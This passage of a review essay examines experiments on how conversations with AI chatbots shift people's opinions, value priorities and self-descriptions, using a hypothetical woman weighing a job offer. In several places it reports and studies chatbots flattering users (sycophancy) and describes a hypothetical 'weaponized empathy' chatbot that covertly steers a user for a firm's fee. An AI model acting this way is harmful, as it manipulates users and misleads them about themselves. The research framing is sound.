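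Written reflection left people less confident that they understood the policy than those who had watched the video (d = −0.20). It also made their positions slightly more extreme (d = 0.14), perhaps because people who think alone mostly find reasons for what they already believe. Those who talked to the AI felt more empathy for people on the other side than the writers did (d = 0.15) and said they understood the other side's reasons better (d = 0.17). These differences are small and based on self-ratings. After the discussion, the writers still felt less empathy than the AI group and were still less confident that they understood the policy than the video group, but the differences in extremity and in self-rated understanding of the other side's reasons were no longer statistically significant.

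### Less extreme opinions

Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, also found that conversation and writing had different effects. In two experiments with 5,000 participants in total, a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position on a disputed American policy. In the first experiment, people with extreme positions on mental-health-based gun regulation became more moderate, whereas the writers in the study by Li and colleagues became more extreme. The effect was larger than in comparison groups that reflected in writing, used an AI to manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

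The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, but compared the Socratic chatbot only with the grammar-correcting one. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations are useful evidence because someone who only wants to give the expected answer has less reason to back it with money. The effects had only partly persisted after a month.

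In their conversations, people who talked to the Socratic chatbot considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not get better. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, stress that the chatbot supplied no outside information, and interpret the result as a sign that AI can moderate people's views by helping them reflect instead of persuading them. Participants also felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups.

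However, the effects were concentrated among people who had been unsure of their position, tended to follow the views of political leaders, and rarely dealt with supporters of the other party. These people may have had the most left to think through, or they may have been the easiest to influence. Their sense of control does not show which is true, because people can be influenced without noticing.

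A more moderate opinion doesn't show that someone has reflected either, because open argument can produce the same shift towards the middle as Socratic questions. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans talk to a chatbot about topics such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. People whose chatbot argued firmly against their views ended up with less extreme views than people who chatted about something non-political. If the chatbot also accepted their position and asked questions, they felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them.

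### Outside politics, writing often does as well

Research on learning gives less reason to prefer a chatbot. *Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with computer science students in Canada. In the first, 145 students did an assignment with an AI tutor, and half of them then reflected on the material with the AI. Two weeks later, the students who had reflected averaged 57.3 in an exam and the others averaged 54.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who had reflected became more confident during the session, but the chatbot kept telling students that they were right, and the researchers did not check whether they were, so the confidence may have come from the praise.

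The second experiment compared the AI with a questionnaire of three open questions and with a set of important lecture slides. Average exam scores were 68.3 in the questionnaire group, 66.9 in the AI group and 62.3 in the slides group. Kumar and colleagues suggest that reflection may matter more than the way students do it. The results are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 112 of the 1,068 students on the course clicked on the optional link, leaving fewer than 40 in each group. They were probably also the students most willing to reflect without help.

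In research on mindfulness, a chatbot that gave information did better than one that encouraged reflection. Kumar, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions*, first tested both kinds in a single session with 502 online workers. Both increased people's stated intention to practise mindfulness. Over three weeks, the team then emailed 54 people reminders to do mindfulness exercises. Half of them could talk to Mindy, a friendly cartoon dinosaur that answered questions, and half, chosen independently, could reflect with a chatbot after each exercise video. Access to Mindy raised the rate at which people started exercises by 18 per cent and the rate at which they finished them by 12 per cent. The reflective chatbot made no significant difference to either rate.

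This trial did not cleanly compare information with reflection, because Mindy was available all day, made small talk and playfully nudged people who had not done their exercise, while the reflective chatbot appeared only to people who had already watched the video. The results on stress are also unclear. People without the reflective chatbot reported significantly less stress after their sessions than before, while people with it did not. Over the whole three weeks, the reflective chatbot may have reduced stress (p = 0.07), but only 20 people answered the final survey on which that result is based. A reflective chatbot raised people's stated intentions in one of the two studies but had no detectable effect on what people did in the other, which is a reason for caution about any trial that relies on what people say at the end of a session.

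Two experiments on personal goals come closer to the decisions that people bring to chatbots. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a written questionnaire and with no support. The chatbot and questionnaire groups were about equally likely to feel that the exercise had structured their reflection, which explained part of the benefit of both. Compared with the questionnaire, the chatbot seemed to add accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone for one's progress. Users were more satisfied with the chatbot than with the questionnaire at first (d = 0.52), but the difference was not significant later. The chatbot group was no more committed to its goals than the questionnaire group.

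*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people who planned their careers by talking to an AI ended up less committed to their plans than people who did the same exercise in writing. Participants chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills, picked an obstacle and a way round it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered a fixed series of written questions. The researchers ran the trial first with students and then with a national online sample.

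Because both groups did the same exercises, reflection alone cannot explain the difference. Something about the conversation made people less committed to their plans. The AI's follow-up questions may have uncovered existing doubts, in which case some participants may have avoided a career that did not suit them. The conversation may also have made people doubt good choices, or left them feeling that the plan was partly the chatbot's. Commitment scores alone can't show which of these effects occurred.

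### How far these outcomes are from values

The trials measured some outcomes that are more closely related to personal values than others. Exam marks and completed exercises are only distantly related, and the quality of a discussion reflects how someone argues in one ten-minute chat. Intellectual humility concerns how people hold their beliefs, and a person can become more willing to admit mistakes without caring any more or less about security or achievement. Opinions on policies are more closely related to values, because people often support a policy because of a value they hold, but these opinions also depend on what people think the policy would do.

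One participant in the study by Li and colleagues changed their opinion of a policy but apparently not the value behind it. This person first rated the Medicaid work requirement 5 out of 7, on the principle that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, and later how the principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant found the later question "somewhat circular" and told the group that the policy might unfairly hurt people with health problems, but repeated in the same message that people should contribute if they can. By the end, the participant's rating had dropped to 4.

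The results on extreme positions suggest something similar on a larger scale. Enríquez found that the effects hardly spread to issues that people had not discussed. People use the same value to judge many situations, so if talking about abortion had changed how much they cared about tradition or self-direction, their opinions on other issues should have moved as well.

Commitment to a career plan is closest to the woman's situation, but it is not a value either. After a reflective conversation, she could be less sure that she wants the job and more willing to see the move from her partner's side, yet value achievement and benevolence as much as before. Her doubts about the job could also come from a change in how much those values matter to her. Finding out which happened would require a values questionnaire before and after the conversation, which none of these trials included.

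## How neutral AI conversations shift value priorities

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks two chatbots what she should consider. Both mention the salary, the senior post, her partner's attachment to their home and the friends she would leave behind. The first chatbot spends four sentences on the salary and the post, then one on her partner and friends. The second does the reverse. Both replies are accurate and neither recommends anything, but she will probably think more about her career after the first and more about her partner after the second.

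Framing is the choice of which considerations to raise, in what words and with how much emphasis. Mentioning something first or at greater length emphasizes it. Wording matters because "asking your partner to adapt" and "uprooting your partner" can describe the same relocation. An AI that recommends nothing still frames a user's decision, since every reply has to mention some things before others and leave most things out.

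The framing of a conversation can also become more lopsided as it goes on. If the chatbot's first reply is mostly about her career, her answer probably will be too, and the chatbot's next question will follow up on that answer. After five exchanges they may have hardly discussed her partner, although nobody intended this. A fixed text can be just as lopsided, but its framing stays the same as she reads.

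Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to vary the framing while keeping the facts the same. They asked 336 Americans to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether the government should spend less or more on defence. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots and gave a new rating. One chatbot presented the budget in terms of waste and deficits, another stressed that a strong defence supports the economy, and the third stayed balanced. Ratings fell by 0.44 points with the first, rose by 0.18 with the second, and fell by 0.25 with the balanced one.

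This experiment is weak evidence that a neutral chatbot can change people's preferences, though Rahman and colleagues cite it as such. The fall in the balanced group was not statistically significant, and it might have happened without a chatbot, since every participant talked to one about defence. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing either, because the two slanted chatbots were also told to convince the user.

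### A thinking partner and a fixed text

Rahman and colleagues tested neutral conversations more directly and measured values before and after. They preregistered the study and recruited 200 American adults, who each completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and answered part of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire.

The dilemmas came from Reddit posts that Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compiled for *Knowing But Not Doing*. One is much like the woman's decision about the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. The third is about a 23-year-old who has signed a lease on a place two hours away. He pays half the rent at home and provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a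 learning disability.

Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all appeared on screen as an unnamed "thinking partner". They instructed the models to help the reader reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions mentioned no values. Every conversation began with the same message asking for the main things to weigh. Participants then wrote whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

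The other 50 people, a static control group, read about 350 words of AI-written text on the dilemma, on the same screen and under the same "thinking partner" label. The researchers combined this text from the output of the same three models, and it only restated facts and considerations already in the post.

They split the 57 portraits into three sets of 19 and used one set per round, so that no one saw the same portrait twice. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from the short sets correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire. The order of the sets and dilemmas varied between participants. Participants believed the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, so they had less reason to guess the hoped-for answers than people who had just had a lesson on the questionnaire's subject.

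### How the score works

The main outcome was a single number for how much weight someone gives to personal focus compared with social focus. Each set of 19 portraits has four on openness to change (OC), three on self-enhancement (SE), five on conservation (CO) and five on self-transcendence (ST). The remaining two, on humility and face, do not enter the score directly. Rahman and colleagues averaged the portraits for each group of values and calculated:

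(4 OC + 3 SE) / 7 − (5 CO + 5 ST) / 10

A positive score means personal focus gets more weight, and zero means the two are equal. Suppose the woman answers the questionnaire before and after a conversation, and the only change is that she marks every self-enhancement portrait one point higher.

| | Portraits | Before | After | Before, minus her mean | After, minus her mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
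| Openness to change | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 4.00 | 5.00 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Conservation | 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | +0.74 | +0.58 |
| Humility and face | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Mean of all 19 | 19 | 4.26 | 4.42 | 0 | 0 |
| **Personal-focus score** | | **−0.50** | **−0.07** | **−0.50** | **−0.07** |

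Her score rises by 3/7, or about 0.43, because her ratings of three of the seven personal-focus portraits each went up by a point. The increase is the same whether or not the researchers first subtract her mean rating, because subtracting any number from every answer lowers both halves of the formula by that number, which cancels out.

It does not cancel out of the scores for single groups of values, so her adjusted self-transcendence score falls from 0.74 to 0.58 and her adjusted self-enhancement score rises by only 0.84. The personal-focus score is therefore safer to interpret than the adjusted scores used to calculate it.

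### What changed after the conversations

At the start, all four groups gave somewhat more weight to social focus than to personal focus, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). These effects are about as large as those of experiments designed to change values. The effects did not differ detectably between chatbots, and the three groups' average shifts on Schwartz's circle pointed within about ten degrees of each other.

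Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, whose adjusted score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more than in the control group. Multiplying this by 3/7 gives its contribution to the change in personal focus, which is 0.23 to 0.25 points, or more than half of the change for every chatbot. For one person, a rise of that size is modest. Marking two of the three self-enhancement portraits one step higher, and changing nothing else, would raise the adjusted score by 0.56. One of the three portraits is about achievement and two are about power (over people and over resources). The researchers did not analyse them separately, so it is unclear whether people came to care more about doing well or about money and influence.

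The adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell, but much of this apparent loss of concern for others comes from a rise in people's mean rating across all the portraits, through the same arithmetic as in the table. The mean rating rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points, while the unadjusted self-transcendence scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.20.

In the third round, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI. The differences from the control group were now between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

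Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the advice people wrote in the second round resembled what the chatbot had told them. They compared each person's advice with the chatbot's messages from that person's own conversation and from someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with the messages from the person's own conversation, and was also closer to them in meaning. People were not copying, since the longest shared run averaged fewer than two content words. Those whose advice borrowed more did not shift their values more, so the borrowing does not explain the shift.

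People's rankings of their values did not become detectably more alike, which is compatible with a common shift. For example, if one person puts benevolence first and power last, and another puts security first and benevolence last, both can give power a little more weight and still have very different rankings. By the third round, however, people who had talked to an AI differed less in how sharply they separated their most important values from their least important ones. It is unclear why this narrowing appeared only after the shift in personal focus had disappeared.

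Participants could not easily have noticed their priorities shifting. Their ratings of the AI's likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and reply quality did not significantly predict how far their values had moved. With 150 people in the three chatbot groups, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the control group liked its fixed text nearly as much as the others liked their conversations.

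### Other explanations for the shift

The experiment is good evidence that something about the second round differed between the chatbot groups and the control group, but weaker evidence about what differed, because a conversation and a fixed text differ in several ways.

The live chatbots could bring up new considerations, whereas the control text could only repeat what was in the post. If the chatbots often mentioned, for example, how the better-paid job would affect someone's long-term earnings, a static text making the same points might have had the same effect. Participants also spent more time on the second round when they had a conversation, by a median of 3.7 minutes, and had to put their thoughts into at least a few messages. Putting reasons into words may have been enough to shift their priorities, as in Maio and Olson's experiments.

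The study also had no comparison group that talked with a human. A patient friend who asked about the dilemma for ten minutes might have shifted people's priorities just as far and in the same direction. The result therefore can't show that AI differs from the people someone would otherwise have talked to, let alone that it is worse.

The dilemmas themselves may partly explain why the shift was towards personal focus. All three posts are written by the person whose own plans conflict with what others need or want, not by the partner, stepfather or sibling. Someone who talks at length about how to help the 23-year-old is likely to take his side, which is the personal one. The control group read the same posts but spent less time thinking about them. Researchers could test this explanation by retelling the dilemmas from the other side. If the shift then turned towards social focus, its direction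 would come from the perspective in the story and not from the AI.

Participants were also advising strangers. Rahman and colleagues chose this so that everyone would face the same conflict, and they point out that people think about others' problems more abstractly than their own. The woman has her own feelings about her partner and years of knowledge about her job, which could make her harder to influence. But she might also talk to the chatbot for longer, tell it more and come back to it the next day, so the experiment could underestimate the effect as easily as overestimate it.

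### What "temporary" means here

Between the second and third rounds, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 points in the control group. It had been drifting upwards in the control group since the beginning, and this latest rise accounts for about a third of how much the gap narrowed.

The positions on Schwartz's circle show this too. In the third round, the chatbot groups still showed more than half of the shift measured straight after the conversations, in roughly the same direction. By then the control group had also moved towards personal focus, about three-quarters as far as the chatbot groups. Perhaps reading and advising on three such dilemmas eventually pushes everyone that way, and talking to an AI gets them there sooner. Or the control group may have drifted by chance, and the effect of the conversations did fade. An experiment with 50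 people per group can't separate these explanations.

The time scale was also very short. A typical session lasted 29 minutes, and the third round, in which people read about somebody else's problem and wrote advice on it, took about six. The shift may have faded with time, or the new problem may have pushed the old one out of their minds. The woman will not move on to a stranger's dilemma when she closes the chat, so the same points could stay on her mind all evening. Nobody contacted the participants again, so we don't know whether a small change lasted for days or there was no lasting change.

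### Whether people pick up the model's own values

The three chatbots moved people in much the same direction, which suggests a common cause. This was possible partly because each chatbot's replies varied so little. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, messages from the same chatbot to different people about the same dilemma scored 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for what the participants wrote. Everyone assigned to a given chatbot therefore got roughly the same framing, whatever they said to it.

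Rahman and colleagues suspect that this framing reflects the values that the models express. Earlier tests found that commercial models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where people tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement. The experiment did not test this explanation. It did not measure how much each chatbot wrote about personal and social considerations, so it can't show whether people's priorities shifted more when the chatbot focused more on the personal ones. The total amount of text is an unlikely cause, because the number of words people received did not predict how much their priorities shifted.

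Most of the evidence on models' values suggests that people would have moved the other way if they had simply absorbed them. Huang and colleagues gave an older version of the portrait questionnaire to ten models from American and Chinese companies. The models' answers favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence and gave little weight to power and achievement, the two values that make up self-enhancement. Segerer (2025) also found that Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave high priority to self-transcendence values. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), story morals written by models featured security and benevolence more often, and power and achievement less often, than those written by people.

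Such tests are only a rough guide to what a model does in a conversation. Jordan Loewen-Colón, an AI ethics researcher whose team found that nine models scored high on universal care and low on power, warned in an interview about the results that a model can answer the same question differently each time (Morantz, *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*). Huang and colleagues also had their ten models choose between actions in thousands of everyday dilemmas. The values behind these choices correlated only weakly with the questionnaire answers (0.32). The models chose almost identically to one another, which fits the common direction in the experiment. But their average choices also matched those of 47 people almost perfectly (0.99), and it is not obvious why a model that shares the average person's priorities would shift them.

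Tests that put models into sharper conflicts don't support the explanation either. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios that set opposing values against each other, such as a dam that would make one country dominant and ruin its neighbours' rivers. In GPT-5.2's answers, security, universalism and benevolence ranked highest, while achievement ranked seventh of the ten values and power ninth. But these rankings depend heavily on the task. When the researchers told two models to follow a single value, that value came first in every case, even when it was power or hedonism. When they demanded an urgent choice with no compromise, achievement gained weight in nine of the ten models. None of these studies tested a model as a neutral thinking partner, a role that may bring out different priorities.

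One large study partly contradicts the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and converted the answers into Schwartz's values. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the top two values were stimulation and achievement, both of which are personal-focus values. But its answers varied much more than those of most other models, so the ranking may not be stable. When models reasoned step by step before answering, hedonism and achievement gained the most, but only by about 0.05 points each. These results match the direction of the shift in participants' values better than the questionnaire studies do. Because the methods differ so much, it's hard to say which better describes the model that participants talked to.

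It may be more useful to look at the considerations that chatbots raise when they give advice. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 308,210 real conversations with Claude from February 2025. The models are now old, but "healthy boundaries" came up far more often when people asked for relationship advice than in other conversations, which bears directly on the dilemmas. Boundaries protect a person's own needs against the demands of others, so a chatbot that mentions them to someone advising the 18-year-old or the 23-year-old supports the personal side of the conflict. It can do this even if it scores high on benevolence in every questionnaire. However, self-enhancement is about success and power, so talk of boundaries would explain a rise in self-direction better than the rise in self-enhancement that occurred.

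Training can also produce leanings that nobody intended. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained open models to express one of 15 values more strongly, such as honesty or creativity. Other values changed as well, and all 15 versions of the training made the models more validating towards users. A few remarks such as "that's a perceptive point" may leave people feeling more capable, and so more like the ambitious people in the portraits. If so, the shift would have nothing to do with the model's values or the considerations it lists. This is speculation, but researchers could easily test it by comparing chatbots that praise users with ones that don't.

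### A passing shift and a lasting decision

Rahman and colleagues argue that a shift can matter even if it lasts only minutes. They cite research in which the values on a person's mind at the moment of choosing best predicted the choice, and people often turn to a chatbot at that moment. How much the shift matters depends on what the person does next. The woman can reconsider the next day if she has only drafted questions for her partner, but not if she has already resigned.

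An average shift of 0.3 to 0.4 points would not change which side most people favour, because they start too far from zero. Someone who starts at −1.5 will still favour social focus afterwards. If scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread found at the start of the experiment, about a third of people start on the personal side. Moving everyone up by the average effect would raise that to about half, so roughly one person in six would switch sides. This is a rough estimate, and someone who crosses zero on a questionnaire may still not take the job, because that decision also depends on the salary, the partner and the city.

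The researchers had 200 pieces of written advice from the second round, but they did not score which option each one recommended. It is therefore unknown whether people who had talked to an AI were more likely to tell the job-seeker to move or the 23-year-old to leave home. Scoring the existing texts could answer this. If they were more likely to give such advice, it would be the first sign that a neutral conversation can change decisions in this way; otherwise, the shift would be limited to questionnaire answers.

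Even brief shifts in priorities could matter if they push many people in the same direction. People always decide in some passing state of mind. A bad day at work, a film or a phone call from a parent can change what feels important for an hour, and nobody thinks this makes people's decisions less their own. A sceptic could fairly say the same about a chatbot's effect on any one person. Across many people, though, these everyday influences pull in different directions and largely cancel out. A lean shared by a few widely used chatbots would not cancel out. It could tilt a large number of decisions slightly the same way, even if each shift faded within hours and left no mark on anyone's lasting values, as long as the lean was present each time people had something to decide.

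A passing shift in someone's priorities can also outlast the conversation if a computer system records it, as could happen with reward models like those of Blair and colleagues. An AI could then act on those priorities for months after the user stopped holding them. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values taken straight after a conversation with an AI may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. They suggest measuring people's values beforehand or asking again after a delay.

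## How talking to an AI changes the way people see themselves

Besides shifting people's value priorities, a conversation with a chatbot could change how they see themselves. The woman with the job offer might spend an evening with a chatbot that is upbeat about everything, take on its manner, and come away describing herself as enthusiastic. The chatbot might tell her that she seems driven by achievement, and she might accept the description. Or it might flatter her by saying that few people think about a decision so carefully. These influences can all occur in one conversation, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

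### Taking on the AI's manner

When two people talk, their descriptions of themselves tend to become more alike, and Christopher Welker and colleagues found in 2024 that a single conversation can be enough. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI has the same effect. They randomly assigned 92 American adults to discuss either personal or impersonal topics with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The personal topics included what people were most grateful for and what they would do if time and money were no object. The impersonal ones included colonising Mars and why cats are so popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

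Before and afterwards, people rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100 per cent. Twelve of the traits were flattering, such as cheerful, confident and loyal, and eight were unflattering, such as selfish, cranky and vain. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far each person was from the AI:

distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

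Here, s is the person's rating of a trait and a is the AI's, both from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's rating for "cheerful" was 0.785, so someone who answered 0.6 was 0.185 away. The distance is the sum of the 20 gaps, so it is 0 for identical ratings and can't exceed 20.

In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. Per trait, the gap between person and AI narrowed from about 21 points out of 100 to about 19, a small change (d = −0.22). In the impersonal group, the average distance fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026), but the contrast is not as sharp as that suggests, because the impersonal group's distance fell nearly half as much as the personal group's, and its change would have been narrowly significant without the correction for multiple comparisons.

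Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 (72 per cent) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. This is consistent with the AI influencing people without their knowing, but the change was also small. Across the whole experiment, people's two ratings of the same trait differed by about eight points on average, up or down, so a two-point drift towards the AI would be hard to notice.

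It is also unclear whether the AI's personality caused the drift. Nobody in the experiment talked to a human partner or answered the same questions on paper. Someone who spends nine minutes on what they are proud of and grateful for may feel better about themselves even without an AI. That would move their ratings in much the same direction as copying GPT-4o, because GPT-4o rated itself above 65 on every flattering trait and below 18 on every unflattering one.

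The two explanations predict clearly different results only for the four flattering traits on which people began well above GPT-4o. The table shows these four and, for comparison, three on which the predictions agree. The averages cover all 92 people.

| Trait | GPT-4o | People before | People after | If people copy the AI | If people feel better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 | Rise | Rise |
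| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 | Fall | Fall |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 | Fall | Fall |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Fall | Rise |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Fall | Rise |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Fall | Rise |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Fall | Rise |

Of the four traits on which the two explanations make different predictions, two rose and two fell, none by more than two points, so the ratings don't support one explanation over the other. The largest changes were in traits for which both explanations predict the same result, and one would expect two of these, being cranky and being hot-tempered, to vary with mood.

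Li and colleagues also found that people whose ratings moved further towards the AI's enjoyed the conversation more. They suggest that becoming more similar to the AI helped people understand it and feel that they shared its outlook, but a better mood would produce the same correlation. An experiment with a gloomy or reserved chatbot could distinguish the two explanations. If people rated themselves as less cheerful after telling it about their proudest achievement, mood would be a poor explanation. The researchers recommend varying the AI's personality in future experiments.

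They were also concerned that many people who talk to the same model could come to see themselves in the same way. To test this, they compared every pair of people in the personal group. The average distance within a pair fell from 5.32 to 5.07, or about 5 per cent. The researchers report this as highly significant, but their test treats the 1,035 pairs as independent when they come from only 46 people. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one unusual person who drifts towards the average shrinks 45 distances. The fall may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than they report. A general improvement in mood could cause it too, because people who all rate themselves close to zero for crankiness can't differ much. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's rankings of their values did not detectably converge.

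Li and colleagues describe the change as a short-term shift, and they did not measure the participants again later. They think the change could build up over repeated conversations, as studies of human conversation suggest, but they have not tested this.

### Accepting the AI's description

A chatbot can also influence people's self-concept by telling them what they are like. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own networks and asked them to chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to behave like a good friend, without mentioning values. Participants told it about their jobs, holidays, video games and worries, in 159 messages on average. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire.

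A language model then read each participant's chats and predicted how that person would answer the same questionnaire, giving a reason for each answer. In a long interview, participants explored a map of everything they had talked about, read replies an AI had written in their voice, and compared the AI's chart of their values with the chart based on their own answers.

The AI gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6 per cent of the time. This was better than chance, since random answers would match exactly one time in six and come within a point no more than half the time. But the AI could come close without knowing the person. For the value of forming one's own ideas, it was within a point 75 per cent of the time, yet its agreement with participants scored only 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what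 chance would produce given how both sides used the scale. Probably nearly everyone rated this value highly and the AI did too, without being able to tell who cared about it most. It was better at telling people apart on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

The AI tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that the model's training biased it towards openness to change. The AI also erred because it often treated silence about a topic as indifference. People who chat to a friend about their day rarely bring up national security, and the AI sometimes inferred that they didn't care about it.

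The AI also gave too much weight to small details. It scored one man 2 out of 6 for wanting to be wealthy, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch, though he had given himself 5. A woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist got 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She had given herself 3, because she doesn't much mind what others think.

When participants compared the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 chose the one based on their own answers and five chose the AI's. One of those five realised that she had misread several questions, and another said she always picked answers near the middle and that the AI's bolder ones were closer to the truth.

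By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, though only seven thought that it can have values of its own. People were most impressed when the AI used details of their lives to make connections they had not made themselves. One man rated himself 5 for wanting his country to be secure, and the AI gave him the same rating. He was struck that it had worked this out from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school, because he had never discussed the subject with it.

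Participants also recognised themselves in the replies written in their voice. Each had supplied three questions they would ask a potential friend, such as what love means to them. On average, they rated the AI's answers 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", compared with 2.27 for answers the AI wrote as their opposite. However, answers based on randomly chosen values still scored 3.70, and some participants said these were general enough to suit almost anyone. The ratings also mixed what a reply said with how it sounded, so an AI that copied someone's habit of starting with "oh, hmm" could score well while getting their values wrong. Yun and colleagues say that they studied people's perceptions. The 13 people who were convinced found the AI's account of them familiar, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than the comparison with their questionnaires.

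Their warning about "weaponized empathy" comes from this gap between feeling understood and being understood. They use the term for a chatbot that draws on a person's values to sound caring, but whose purpose is to steer the person or get information out of them. Suppose a recruitment firm ran the chatbot that the woman uses. It could truthfully remind her that she has always wanted to be good at something difficult, without mentioning that the firm earns a fee if she changes jobs. She would find it hard to object because the appeal is to her own values. Day had no hidden aim, and the study did not test whether such a chatbot would work, so the warning is about what someone could build.

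### When a description gives self-knowledge

Being described by someone else can teach people about themselves, and participants valued the chance to see themselves from outside. It can also make people give up a correct belief. One doctoral student seems to have had both experiences.

He had given himself 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the AI gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He also thought the AI had noticed a deep-down wish to be rich, which had come through in his chats despite what he had been telling himself about choosing a PhD.

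The AI inferred his wish for money from things he wrote. He can reread them, consider whether they support that inference, and compare them with choices he has made since. But the AI inferred his attitude to security from his not mentioning it, and a month of small talk could easily leave the subject out whatever his view. The explanation gave him no reason to change his answer other than its fluency. Yun and colleagues treat his response as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment.

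A description of someone is more likely to give them self-knowledge if it points them to evidence they can check independently. One participant had said that caring for nature was important to her, and the AI disagreed. She thought about what she did for the environment, decided it wasn't much, and concluded that she does care but rarely acts on it. She learned something about her behaviour that neither the questionnaire nor the AI had stated.

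To measure how often people merely adopt what they read, researchers could give some participants a false profile, with reasons as fluent as those in the real one, and count how many accept it. Yun and colleagues showed people reversed versions of their charts, but without persuasive explanations. Researchers could also ask friends and relatives to describe each participant. If the woman's picture of herself moved closer to her sister's after a month of chatting, she probably learned something, but if it moved closer only to the chatbot's, she probably adopted its view. Her sister may also be wrong about her, but is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a chatbot.

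Even an accurate description of a user can mislead if it captures a passing state. Someone who talks to a chatbot mainly during exams or a bad month at work will be described as a worried person. Yun and colleagues fear that users may accept such a description as permanent and stop expecting to change. They recommend that chatbots show how a person's values have developed over time, indicate how uncertain their conclusions are, and give reasons for and against each one.

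### Being flattered

Chatbots often praise people without describing them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate them more than they deserve. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with an example in which a researcher proposes a paper on sycophancy and Gemini 3 Pro calls it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". The paper attributes the tendency partly to training on human feedback, and notes that a chatbot is likely to agree both with someone who thinks films are getting longer and with someone who thinks they are getting shorter.

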